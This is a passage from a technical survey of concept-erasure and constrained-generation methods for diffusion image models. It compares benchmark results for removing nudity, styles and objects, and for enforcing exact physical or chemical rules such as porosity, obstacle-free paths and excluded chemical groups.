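|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

AlignGuard's lead is smaller on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion than on CoProV2, whose prompts resemble its training data. The competing methods also used less information. They collapsed when used to remove all 723 concepts, so the researchers gave them only the seven category names.

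The benefit of more data is less clear than Liu and colleagues claim. The violation rate was 10 per cent with a tenth of the pairs and 17 per cent with half of them. Only the full set combined a low violation rate with a high CLIP score.

### Fisher-weighted adaptation

PAIR, which people preferred in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, also uses pairs but no preference loss. The researchers generated pictures of nude people and kept those that ImageGuard recognised as nude. An image editor then put clothes on the people, and a filter discarded pairs whose two images differed too much in structure. For styles and objects, another editor replaced the style with a generic one or removed the object.

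The training target resembles ESD's, with a safe version in place of the empty prompt:

target = a − η(c − a)

Here a is the original model's prediction when it receives the safe picture and caption, and c is its prediction with the unsafe ones. A later training phase uses captions alone, so that the change also works for ordinary prompts.

PAIR also starts its adapter from weights that matter much more for unsafe images than for safe ones. It finds them by computing each weight's Fisher information on both sets of images. Fisher information uses squared gradients to estimate how sensitive the training loss is to a weight. The adapter treats the length and direction of each column of weights separately, and PAIR limits changes in direction because larger ones were associated with more damage to the images' structure.

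In the nudity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ImageGuard judged the I2P images. Structural similarity compares each image with the original model's.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 17.6 | 26.5 | – |
| ESD | 8.0% | 30.1% | 67.4% | 18.7 | 25.3 | 74.6 |
| RECE | 6.3% | 40.6% | 8.4% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 72.0 |
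| PAIR | 2.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 16.9 | 25.1 | 75.1 |

PAIR removed more nudity than ESD but scored only half a point better on preserving the structure of the pictures. ImageGuard's scores may favour PAIR because ImageGuard also selected the training images, but the violation rate measured with NudeNet was just as low, at 1.3 per cent.

The pictures may contribute less to PAIR's protection than its design implies. Kim and colleagues replaced all 1,000 pairs with faulty ones, in which the two pictures were identical or in the wrong order. The violation rate rose to 11.3 per cent, still far below the unprotected model's 51 per cent. They attribute this robustness partly to the captions, so much of the protection may still come from words.

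### Rewards for flow-matching models

Many newer image models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries a sample from noise to an image, typically along a straight path. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains one such model, FLUX.1 Schnell, by scoring the images it generates. This requires prompts and a way to score the images, but no matched images.

The program generates a group of images for a prompt that asks for nudity and gives each a reward:

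reward = neutral − 2 × sensitive + CLIP match with a nudity-free version of the prompt

The "neutral" and "sensitive" scores come from a nudity classifier. An image that scores 0.9 for neutral and 0.1 for sensitive, with a CLIP match of 0.3, gets a reward of 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0. If the two classifier scores are reversed, the reward is −1.4. The program then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average images more likely. Even if every image in the group is nude, the least explicit ones can still score above average, so the model can still learn from them.

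A second reward protects permitted content. For unrelated prompts, it is higher when an image matches the prompt and lower when the image drifts from a reference image. The program uses this reward more often when erasure is going well.

Training with rewards worked well for erasing single concepts but much less well for erasing several at once. When each of ten kinds of object was erased separately, a classifier recognised the erased object only 0.8 per cent as often as before, and the other objects 98 per cent as often. Erasing all ten together raised the FID from 43.6 to 75.1.

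In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teachers while generating its own images. They first used FlowErase-RL to make 12 teachers, one each for nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects. The student starts from noise and generates an image for one of these concepts. At every step, the program compares the student's change to its half-finished image with the change the matching teacher would make to the same image, and trains the student to reduce the squared difference.

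The frozen original model serves as a thirteenth teacher for everyday captions, after the researchers delete words for the erased concepts from those captions. When the original model's share of the training followed a fixed schedule, 33 per cent of the nudity detections remained. This fell to 11 per cent when the program adjusted the share and gave harder concepts more training.

The next table shows the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from all the I2P prompts. EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method for flow-matching models, and DVE corrects the velocity during sampling.

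| Method | Body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 602 | 22.0 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 419 | 21.6 | 31.1 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| DVE | 201 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| FlowErase-RL, nudity only | 53 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| FlowErase-RL, 12 concepts | 168 | 64.7 | 30.4 |
| FlowErase-OPD, 12 concepts | 66 | 21.1 | 32.2 |

FlowErase-OPD came close to its nudity teacher while removing 11 other concepts, without the damage to FID. But Sun and colleagues erased all ten objects in their test, so they give no figures for other objects. The student also depends on its teachers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ESD models as teachers, it left 356 detections, compared with 357 for the ESD nudity model.

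### Rewarding required content

The same training can reward pictures for including required content. If a user asks for three apples, an object detector could count them, and the program could subtract a point for each apple too many or too few. A demographic rule, such as an even mix of men and women among pictures of doctors, would need a reward for a whole batch, since a single portrait can't show the mix.

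*FlowErase-RL* already includes a simple reward of this kind, which is higher when an image matches a permitted prompt. The CLIP score on COCO captions rose from 31.3 to 32.6 in the model with nudity erased. This is weak evidence that the images followed their prompts better, because CLIP also supplied the reward. A count by an independent detector would be a better test.

### Where the training goes wrong

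A model can earn a reward without making the intended change. For objects, FlowErase-RL's erasure reward is only the CLIP match with a prompt that leaves the object out, and a street scene with a gas pump can still match "a street" quite well. When this was the only reward used to erase gas pumps, recognition of them stayed at 89 per cent of its original level. Adding the reward for unrelated prompts reduced recognition to zero, though it is unclear why this helped.

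When a classifier supplies the reward, the model trained on it also learns from the classifier's errors. In FlowErase-RL's nudity test, detections of female breasts fell from 188 to 13, but those of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11. The male counts are small, but a rise would be expected if the classifier often missed male nudity. The increase was visible because the test used NudeNet, a detector that had no part in the training.

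The set of pairs can also be too narrow. If every unsafe picture shows one nude person facing the camera, the model may learn little about avoiding nudity in crowds or oil paintings. Park and colleagues also warn that DUO can affect permitted concepts that look very similar to the erased one. Swimwear is a likely example. They suggest adding pairs that contain such concepts, but did not test this.

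Training with rewards can make a model's images less varied, a drawback that *FlowErase-RL* acknowledges. The training keeps favouring the best-scoring images in each group, so a model may end up repeating one safe composition. FID would probably not reveal this if each caption contributes only one picture. An evaluator would have to generate many images from the same prompt and compare them.

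## What does concept erasure leave behind, and what else does it damage?

Suppose a model with "dog" erased draws a sofa when the prompt asks for a dog. The erasure may have removed the model's ability to draw dogs, or only the link between that ability and the word. Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters because deliberate attempts have recovered supposedly erased concepts from many models, and a concept the model can still draw can also return by accident.

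*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes destruction-based removal, in which the model loses the concept, from guidance-based avoidance, in which the prompt no longer leads the model to it. If the concept "dog" is destroyed, the prompt still pushes the latent toward dogs, but the model can no longer draw one. It should consistently produce a similar concept instead, perhaps a wolf. Other cues should not bring dogs back, and related concepts will probably be damaged. With avoidance, the word "dog" no longer gives the model a clear direction, so the replacement images should vary. Related concepts should survive better, but a dog may still appear if another cue points to one.

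The replacement pictures tended to converge on one alternative with gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at generating the concept. They varied much more with ESD.

### Finishing a picture that another model began

Lu and colleagues tested whether erased models retain knowledge of the erased concept. They used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to start generating a picture of the concept, then passed the partly denoised latent to the erased model after 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. They did this for ten objects and three art styles, and used a classifier to check whether the finished picture showed the concept.

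| Method | Concept appears, plain prompt | Concept appears, handed over at step 5 | Concept appears, handed over at step 10 | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
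| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With plain prompts, all seven methods appear to erase the concept nearly completely. When given a half-finished picture to complete, models treated with UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD often produce the concept, and UCE's rate is not far below the original model's 78 per cent. STEREO, which combines fine-tuning with a search for prompts that still produce the concept, has a perfect score on plain prompts, but the concept appears in a fifth of the pictures handed over at step 10.

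The original model's first ten steps partly explain these pictures, since they largely fix the composition. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the model erased with gradient ascent completed the concept only 3 per cent of the time from the same start. But gradient ascent also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so part of its low rate may reflect a general loss of the ability to generate images.

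Task Vector fine-tunes a model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. It did well in the hand-over test but not when the researchers cut a hole in a picture for the erased model to fill. The model still restored a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The average scores for this test are hard to use because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied, and recognised the concept at least 60 per cent of the time for every method.

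The choice of sampler also affects whether erased concepts reappear. They hardly ever appeared with the standard sampler for these tests, which adds no fresh noise after the start. With DDPM, a common sampler that adds noise at each step, the classifier recognised the concept in 13 per cent of ESD-u's pictures, 17 per cent of UCE's and 20 per cent of ESD-x's. These figures may overstate the rate for a single picture, because the researchers may have kept the best of several attempts, as they did in their main noise test. Still, an operator could easily switch samplers for reasons unrelated to safety.

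### Learned embeddings and edited pictures

Many people give an image model more than a prompt. Personalisation tools learn an embedding from a user's photographs, and editing tools work backward from an existing picture to a starting latent. Weng and colleagues' benchmark, M-ErasureBench, tests both kinds of input with the same ten everyday objects it uses in its prompt tests. The percentages below are the share of images in which the erased object appeared. For the edited pictures, the prompt was empty.

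| Method | Ordinary prompts | Embedding learned on original model | Embedding learned on erased model | Latent from original model | Latent from erased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 41.2% | 91.1% | 57.3% | 92.9% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 35.7% | 90.4% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 12.4% | 56.0% | 79.0% | 94.4% |

The results for learned embeddings are the better evidence of retained knowledge. An embedding contains far fewer numbers than an image, so most of the detail in a new picture of an airplane has to come from the erased model's weights. A latent computed from a photograph of an airplane already encodes the airplane. Running the same model backward and then forward with an empty prompt should roughly restore the photograph, whatever the model knows about airplanes, so the last column is weak evidence of what it knows.

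UCE's 95.2 per cent is also easy to explain, because UCE changes only how the network reads words, and an empty prompt gives that change almost nothing to act on. The figures still matter to a service that lets users edit pictures, because a safeguard tested only with prompts would hardly affect them. Naming the erased object in the prompt helped, but the object still appeared more than half the time in the tests with latents from the erased model.

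Weng and colleagues offer a remedy, IRECE, that works during sampling. About a fifth of the way through, it computes a cross-attention map for the erased concept and marks every place where the value is at least 0.4. It replaces the latent there with fresh noise, and the erased model carries on from the result:

new latent = (1 − mask) × latent + mask × noise

In the hardest test, which used latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE. The abstract's "up to 40%" understates these reductions. Airplanes and ships mostly vanished, while cats and dogs were replaced by something else. However, a third to a half of the objects remained. Like other changes to sampling, IRECE also cannot protect a downloaded model.

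### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it to add a style or improve its pictures. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can accidentally bring back an erased concept, an effect they call "concept resurgence". They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen images from the same domain, leaving out the erased concepts. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities.

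The table gives the share of test images that showed the erased content before and after this fine-tuning, for five of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects were automobiles, ships and birds. The unsafe content was self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, tested with I2P prompts and detected with the Q16 classifier.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
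| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

Ordinary training reversed most of the erasure done by ESD and EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method. The fictional character Iron Man returned less often, in 10 per cent of ESD's images and 37 per cent of EraseDiff's. UCE's erasure of named people and objects largely persisted. Its stability on unsafe content is less impressive, because it had removed so little of that content.

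After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 training steps on 250 images were enough to bring some back. Those images were more closely related to the erased concepts than the researchers suggest, since pictures of one celebrity teach a model about faces and red carpets in general. A model fine-tuned only on landscapes might not recover celebrities at all, but people do fine-tune on portraits.

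Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model. The erased concept occupies certain directions in the weights, and fine-tuning pushes the weights along directions of its own. If the two overlap, training on the new images also restores part of the concept. For a latent with image share α and noise share σ, the weights in the concept's directions change by at least:

2σ√γ / (α²v + σ²)

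Here γ measures the overlap, and v is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along the concept's directions. If σ² is 0.1, α² is 0.9 and γ is 0.04, the change is at least 0.13 when v is 1 and at least 1.16 when v is 0.01. A small overlap can therefore have a large effect when the fine-tuning images hardly vary along those directions.

The formula takes γ from the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with the concept. If a single direction has no overlap, γ is zero and so is the guaranteed change, even when the other directions overlap a great deal. The formula therefore does not support the researchers' conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

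They also found that erased objects appeared in images whose prompts had not asked for them. For example, one model that was fine-tuned after automobiles had been erased produced an automobile when prompted for an airplane. This happened with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE in at least one of the object tests, so UCE does not fully resist resurgence. For a service that has erased violent content, this would be worse than an ordinary failure because the user would not have asked for the violent content.

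### Sub-types that survive and neighbours that do not

Erasing a concept from a diffusion model can leave part of it behind and also damage other concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measures both problems with 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects. Each object appears alone and with every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, as in "a small red wooden car". A model with "car" erased should no longer draw a red car but should still draw a red bus.

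The researchers tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. After erasure, CLIP recognised the erased objects and their variants in 23 to 34 per cent of the images, down from 93 per cent. For example, models with "bird" erased still drew a red bird. RECE removed the most, and SPM, which trains small adapters, removed the least. Recognition of everything else fell from 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent, with UCE doing the least damage. The losses were largest for concepts close to the erased one. For example, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

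Erasing a broad category by name usually failed to remove the things in it. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars, still produced a vehicle in 92 to 95 per cent of images, compared with 96 per cent before erasure. In seven of the 11 categories, including animals, food and furniture, every method left the rate above 80 per cent. The rate was lowest for "indoor", at 57 to 62 per cent. An operator who wants to prohibit weapons would therefore have to list guns, knives and other weapons separately.

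Synonyms of an erased concept can also remain. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared noise predictions before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little.

Saha and colleagues found that erasing all 63 variants of an object one after another removed it more thoroughly than erasing them together. That comparison measures only how often the object still appears. In the test with 100 celebrities by Wu, Lu and colleagues, successive edits badly damaged most models, so erasing variants one after another may also do serious damage.

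Erasure can also cause a description to move to the wrong object. Given a prompt such as "a wooden bench and a bird", the unedited model applied the bench's description to the other object in 35 per cent of images. Once the bench is erased, the image may have no bench for "wooden" to describe, and cross-attention can shift the word to the bird, which comes out wooden. This kind of error rose by 17 to 26 percentage points across the six methods.

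*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests erasure methods on 33 concepts, including celebrities, styles and prohibited content. It also measures how much computation each method needs and includes prompts in several languages. *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs competing methods on one base model, scores them on nine metrics and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. This should remove some of the differences in set-up that make results from separate papers hard to compare.

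### Adversarial training and its price

AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and AEGIS address the gaps in erasure by alternating between two steps. They search for an embedding that still makes the partly erased model generate the concept, then train the model to suppress that embedding too.

The search makes training slow because, at every step, the program has to average the model's error over many noisy latents to judge a candidate embedding accurately. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared searches of ten steps. A search with 100 latents produced images with a CLIP score of 26.2 for the target concept, compared with 25.0 for AdvUnlearn's search, which uses ten latents, and 23.8 for a search with one. A weak search gives the second stage less accurate information about what remains to be erased.

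Their own method, S-GRACE, uses a single latent but adds a penalty when the original text encoder places the embedding far from the concept. This raised the score to 24.7. It then retrains only the text encoder, which is much smaller than the denoising network, by lowering this loss:

[1 + sim(T(concept), T′(found))] + a[1 − sim(T(found), T′(found))] + b‖T(anchor) − T′(anchor)‖²

T is the original encoder, T′ is the one in training, and sim is cosine similarity. The first term takes the embedding that the search found and pushes it away from the concept. The second keeps that embedding close to its old position, so that it turns into something similar rather than arbitrary. The last holds harmless related prompts in place. Erasing one concept takes about four minutes.

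Yin and colleagues tested for nudity with 142 I2P prompts and three kinds of adversarial prompt. The violation rate in the table is the average across these four prompt sets.

| Method | Violation rate | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.1% | 31.3 | 14.1 |
| ESD | 48.8% | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.4% | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| CPE | 17.8% | 31.2 | 13.9 |
| S-GRACE | 8.8% | 29.4 | 15.0 |

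AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both lose about two points of CLIP score. CPE, another adversarial method, is nearly as safe as AdvUnlearn and loses almost nothing, so adversarial methods don't have to lower the score this much. Erasing concepts that take many forms is less effective and harms image quality more. For violence, S-GRACE lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 85 to 23 per cent and raised the FID to 16.0. For illegal activity, half of the attempts still succeeded, and the FID was 17.3.

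The quality terms in the loss are essential. When the researchers dropped the last one, the violation rate on one set of adversarial prompts fell to zero, but the model stopped producing coherent pictures, with the FID rising to 87 and the CLIP score falling to 16.7.

AEGIS changes what the model moves away from. Where ESD pushes the prediction away from the word "nudity", AEGIS pushes it away from an embedding that it keeps adjusting toward the middle of the whole group of related words. To protect other concepts, it needs no list and no extra images. It watches whether the erasure gradient g is about to carry the weights further from their original values. If r is the difference between the current and original weights, and g and r point in opposing directions, the program uses this gradient instead:

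g − ω(g·r / ‖r‖²)r

Suppose r is (0, 1) and g is (3, −2). Because training steps go against the gradient, the −2 would push the second weight further from its original value. With ω = 1, the corrected gradient is (3, 0), which leaves that weight unchanged. With ω = 0.5, it is (3, −1), which halves the push. AEGIS keeps ω small at first so that the erasure can take effect.

In the nudity test by Li and colleagues, AEGIS had a violation rate of 12 per cent on P4D prompts, compared with 80 per cent for AdvUnlearn and 88 per cent for ESD. Its FID was 17.4, against 16.7 for the unprotected model and 19.3 for AdvUnlearn. SalUn, a method that retrains the weights most relevant to the concept, had a violation rate fairly close to that of AEGIS, at 20 per cent, but its FID was 33.6.

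AdvUnlearn's violation rate on UnlearnDiffAtk prompts is 65 per cent in Li and colleagues' tests, but 21 per cent in the S-GRACE paper. Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, while AdvUnlearn can also train the text encoder, which probably explains most of the gap. The higher figure is more relevant for a downloadable model, because a user can replace a retrained encoder with the original.

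Searching for dangerous embeddings also does not prevent the side effects of erasing by name. In tests by Saha and colleagues, AdvUnlearn with "vehicle" erased still drew vehicles in 93 per cent of images when the prompt named a particular kind of vehicle. Its recognition rate for concepts it should have kept was 55 per cent, lower than UCE's. Receler, which also trains on adversarial prompts, resisted learned embeddings better than ESD and UCE in M-ErasureBench but did no better with latents from the erased model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE still fails against one known attack. The resurgence study tested seven methods but not AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE or AEGIS, so it does not show whether their protection would survive a user's later fine-tuning.

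## Can these methods enforce exact domain rules?

Even the best erasure methods leave some violations, so they cannot enforce a hard constraint such as the engineer's requirement of exactly 20 per cent porosity. Other rules are just as strict. A robot's route is useless if it passes through a wall, and so is a drug candidate that contains a chemical group the chemist has ruled out as toxic.

Prompts and classifier-free guidance change how likely each output is, but they don't check whether it meets a rule. Suppose a model prompted for 20 per cent porosity produces samples whose porosity follows a bell curve around 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the tolerance is 3 points either way, about a third of the samples will fall outside it. Stronger guidance may narrow the curve, but some samples will still fall outside the tolerance, and hardly any will have a porosity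 of exactly 20 per cent.

*Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) measured how often conditional models fail to meet exact requirements that they receive as an extra input. In one test, a model had to plan a path around obstacles whose positions it received. A single attempt avoided every obstacle in 77.1 per cent of cases on one map and 53.3 per cent on another. In a second test, a video model received two real frames of a falling object and had to continue the clip. In 100 runs, it never placed the object exactly where the equations of motion required.

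### Projection after every step

Their own method, Projected Diffusion Models (PDM), corrects the sample while it forms. After each denoising step, PDM replaces the sample with the nearest one that satisfies the rule. This operation, P, is a projection:

new sample = P(x + γ∇log p(x) + √(2γ) n)

Here x is the current sample, γ is the step size and n is fresh noise. The part in brackets is an ordinary denoising step. P takes the result of that step, x′, and returns the nearest permitted point, which is the y that minimizes ‖y − x′‖². PDM takes 100 small steps at each of ten noise levels, so it can project up to 1,000 times per sample.

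Suppose a sample has four values, (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9), and the rule requires an average of 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the values have to fall by 0.4 in total. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8), at a distance of 0.2 from the original. Taking the whole 0.4 from the third value would also satisfy the rule, but (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9) is twice as far away. The projection picks the closest sample that satisfies the rule, so it spreads the correction evenly.

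The porosity rule in the PDM experiments is based on the number of pores, not the average pixel value. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and every pixel below 0 counts as a pore. If an image has too many pores, the program raises the pore pixels closest to 0 until the count is right. For example, a ten-pixel image might have pores at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. A target of 20 per cent allows two pores, so the program raises only the −0.1 pixel to 0, which hardly changes the image.

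Projecting only once, at the end, would also give the right count, but in the researchers' tests it made the material images visibly worse. For paths, passing the conditional model's finished output to an optimisation program left the success rates at 77.1 and 53.3 per cent. Because PDM projects at every step, the network can adapt the rest of the sample to each correction. The steps also shrink as the noise falls, so later steps move the sample less far from the permitted region and need only small corrections.

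PDM found a collision-free path on every attempt on both maps. In videos, it placed the falling object exactly, even under the Moon's gravity, although the training clips showed only the Earth's. The projection was simple in this case because the program could cut the object out of the frame and paste it in the calculated position. In animations of people, PDM stopped figures from sinking into the floor or floating above it, while PhysDiff, an earlier method that uses a physics simulator, left some of these errors. But PhysDiff's motions were closer to real ones, with an FID of 0.43 to 0.51 compared with 0.71 for PDM.

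PDM does not work well with every diffusion model. It produced no usable images of materials when applied to models trained with a variational objective, which other implementations use.

The cost depends on how hard the projection is to compute. These are the average times for one sample:

| Task | Conditional model | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Porous material | 18.5 s | 26.9 s |
| Falling object | 35.3 s | 48.9 s |
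| Human motion | 13.8 s | 682 s |
| Path around obstacles | 0.56 s | 383 s |

The two slowest tasks ran their projections on ordinary processors, and the researchers had not tried to make the code fast. Even so, for paths, it may be faster to sample repeatedly from the conditional model and use a program to check for collisions, so that an operator can discard the failures. The conditional model could generate about 680 paths in the time PDM needs for one. At a success rate of 53.3 per cent, all the paths in a batch of ten would fail about once in 2,000 batches if the attempts were independent. But the success rate varied widely, so the conditional model may fail nearly every time on some problems.

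Trying again works much less well for an exact porosity. Each PDM image has 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536. With the bell curve in the earlier example, about one sample in 5,000 would have exactly the right number of pores. At 18.5 seconds per sample, finding one would take about a day, compared with 27 seconds for PDM.

### Which guarantees depend on convexity

Christopher and colleagues' guarantee for PDM covers only convex rules. A rule is convex if every mixture of two permitted samples is also permitted. The averaging rule is convex because any mixture of two lists that each average 0.5 also averages 0.5. Obstacle avoidance is not convex, because the midpoint between a path that passes the obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right can be a path straight through it.

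For a convex rule, standard optimisation methods reliably find the single nearest permitted point. For other rules, a program can stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a valid solution exists elsewhere. PDM scored perfectly in experiments on two maps, but it could therefore still fail on another.

The PDM paper extends its guarantee for convex rules to the porosity experiment, but a pixel count is not a convex rule. The two-pixel images (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.2) each have one pore, while their average, (0.2, 0.2), has none. PDM still gets the porosity exactly right because the program can sort the pixels and compute the projection directly, so the last projection always produces the required count. Any rule whose projection a program can compute exactly gives the same assurance, whether convex or not.

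### Correcting a latent

PDM works on pixels or coordinates, but Stable Diffusion denoises a latent, which has no pixels to count. Nobody has a formula for the set of latents that decode to images with 20 per cent porosity, so a program cannot project onto that set.

In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025) tested a workaround that decodes the latent, projects the image and encodes the result again, but the images lost essential features of the material. They also trained a network to correct latents directly, which failed too.

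Their solution uses the decoded image only to measure the violation. At each denoising step, the program decodes the latent, calculates how far the image is from satisfying the rule, and traces this error back through the decoder to each entry of the latent. It then adjusts the latent by gradient descent to lower:

g(D(y)) + ‖D(y) − D(z)‖² / 2λ

D is the decoder, z is the latent before the correction, y is the corrected latent, and g measures the violation. The second term keeps the new picture close to the old one, and λ sets how much the picture may change. The program repeats the adjustment until the violation falls below a tolerance. Classifier guidance also follows a gradient, but it usually takes one step and continues regardless of the result.

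In a toy version, the latent is a single number z, and the decoder turns it into two pixels, z and 3z, whose average must be 0.5. At z = 0.4, the average is 0.8. If g is the squared error, (2z − 0.5)², its gradient there is 4(2z − 0.5) = 1.2. With the second term left out and a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers z to 0.28 and the average to 0.56. The next update lowers the average to 0.512. Each update removes four fifths of the remaining error, so the average approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it.

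To enforce an exact rule, the program can therefore project the decoded image once more at the end. This final projection guarantees that the image satisfies the rule, and the earlier corrections to the latent keep the final change small enough not to spoil the image.

### Porous materials, stress curves and a cartoon mouse

Zampini and colleagues first tested the method on porous materials, using small patches of microscope images enlarged to 1024 × 1024 pixels. The target porosities included 30 and 50 per cent, and the training data often contained no examples of the high targets.

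| Method | Porosity off by more than 10% | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, porosity in the prompt | 68.4% | 10.8 |
| PDM | 0% | 30.7 |
| Latent correction | 0% | 13.5 |

A margin of 10 per cent is generous for a hard constraint, but Zampini and colleagues report that their method met the porosity targets exactly. The prompted model has the best FID, but two thirds of its samples break the rule. Latent correction also produced more realistic pore sizes. At 30 per cent porosity, their distribution had a squared error of 0.47 relative to real samples, compared with 1.58 for the prompted model.

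The second test concerned metamaterials, structures whose shape gives them unusual mechanical properties. The engineer specifies a stress-strain curve, which describes how the stress in the structure rises as a press compresses it. The Abaqus simulator calculates the curve for a given shape but provides no gradient, so the program makes ten slightly altered copies of the shape, simulates each one, and estimates the gradient from the differences. For example, if the error between the simulated and specified curves is 1.21 when a wall is 0.1 thicker and 0.81 when it is 0.1 thinner, the slope is 0.40 / 0.2 = 2, so the program makes the wall thinner.

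Each round of latent correction took about 30 seconds. In one example, five rounds reduced the squared error from 179.5 to 1.2. On average, latent correction had an error of 1.4, and 5 per cent of its shapes were physically inconsistent. An earlier method designed for this task had an average error of 6.4, with 20 per cent of shapes inconsistent, and a conditional Stable Diffusion model had an average error of 7.1, with 55 per cent inconsistent.

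One inconsistent shape in twenty is too many for a hard constraint. An early version of Zampini and colleagues' paper listed this experiment among those with a guarantee, but the final version classes the experiment's rule as non-convex. The result also depends on the simulator, because if Abaqus is wrong about how a shape buckles, the shape can match the target curve closely in simulation but not in reality.

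In the third test, the model had to avoid drawing Mickey Mouse. This rule can't be written as a formula, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Mickey from Jerry, the mouse in *Tom and Jerry*. When the classifier detected Mickey in a half-finished image, the program adjusted the latent until the image's features were close to those of typical Jerry pictures. Mickey appeared in 33 per cent of images from the conditional model, 29 per cent from PDM and 10 per cent from the model with latent correction. PDM was at a disadvantage because it could only handle images of 64 × 64 pixels, which the researchers then enlarged.

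The classifier in this test is a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for a rule a program cannot calculate directly. Using it makes a hard rule soft, because the correction can only make the image pass the classifier. The classifier labelled just over 87 per cent of new test images correctly, so some pictures of Mickey would pass even if every correction succeeded. It also covered only two characters, so it could not protect the owner of a third.

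### Logical rules

Some rules are conditions that a sample either meets or fails, such as the absence of a particular chemical group. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) extends projection to such conditions. Its method, Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion, takes a list of conditions and searches for the nearest sample that meets all of them.

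A yes-or-no condition has no gradient, so the program replaces it with a number v that measures the size of the violation. It then minimises:

distance from the original sample + λv + (μ/2)v²

After each minimisation, the program raises λ by μ times the violation v, so the penalty grows while the violation lasts. Suppose a value starts at 0.9, the rule caps it at 0.5, the distance from 0.9 is squared, and μ is 2. With λ at 0, the minimum is at 0.7, which violates the rule by 0.2. This raises λ to 0.4, and the next two minima are at 0.6 and 0.55. The program stops when the violation is within the tolerance.

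The researchers applied the method to molecules written as text, with letters for atoms and symbols for bonds. The diffusion model starts from random symbols and, at each step, predicts the probability of every symbol at every position. A projection changes these probabilities just enough that the most probable text obeys the rules. The rules excluded five chemical groups and any molecule already in the training data. For each group, the researchers wrote a repair, such as converting an aldehyde into an alcohol, and a cruder fallback in case the first repair produced an invalid molecule.

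Each of the five groups appeared in 8 to 17 per cent of the base model's molecules without these rules, but in none with them. The share of molecules that failed the novelty rule fell from 70.8 to 1.4 per cent, and the number of new molecules without any of the five groups rose from 132 to 474.

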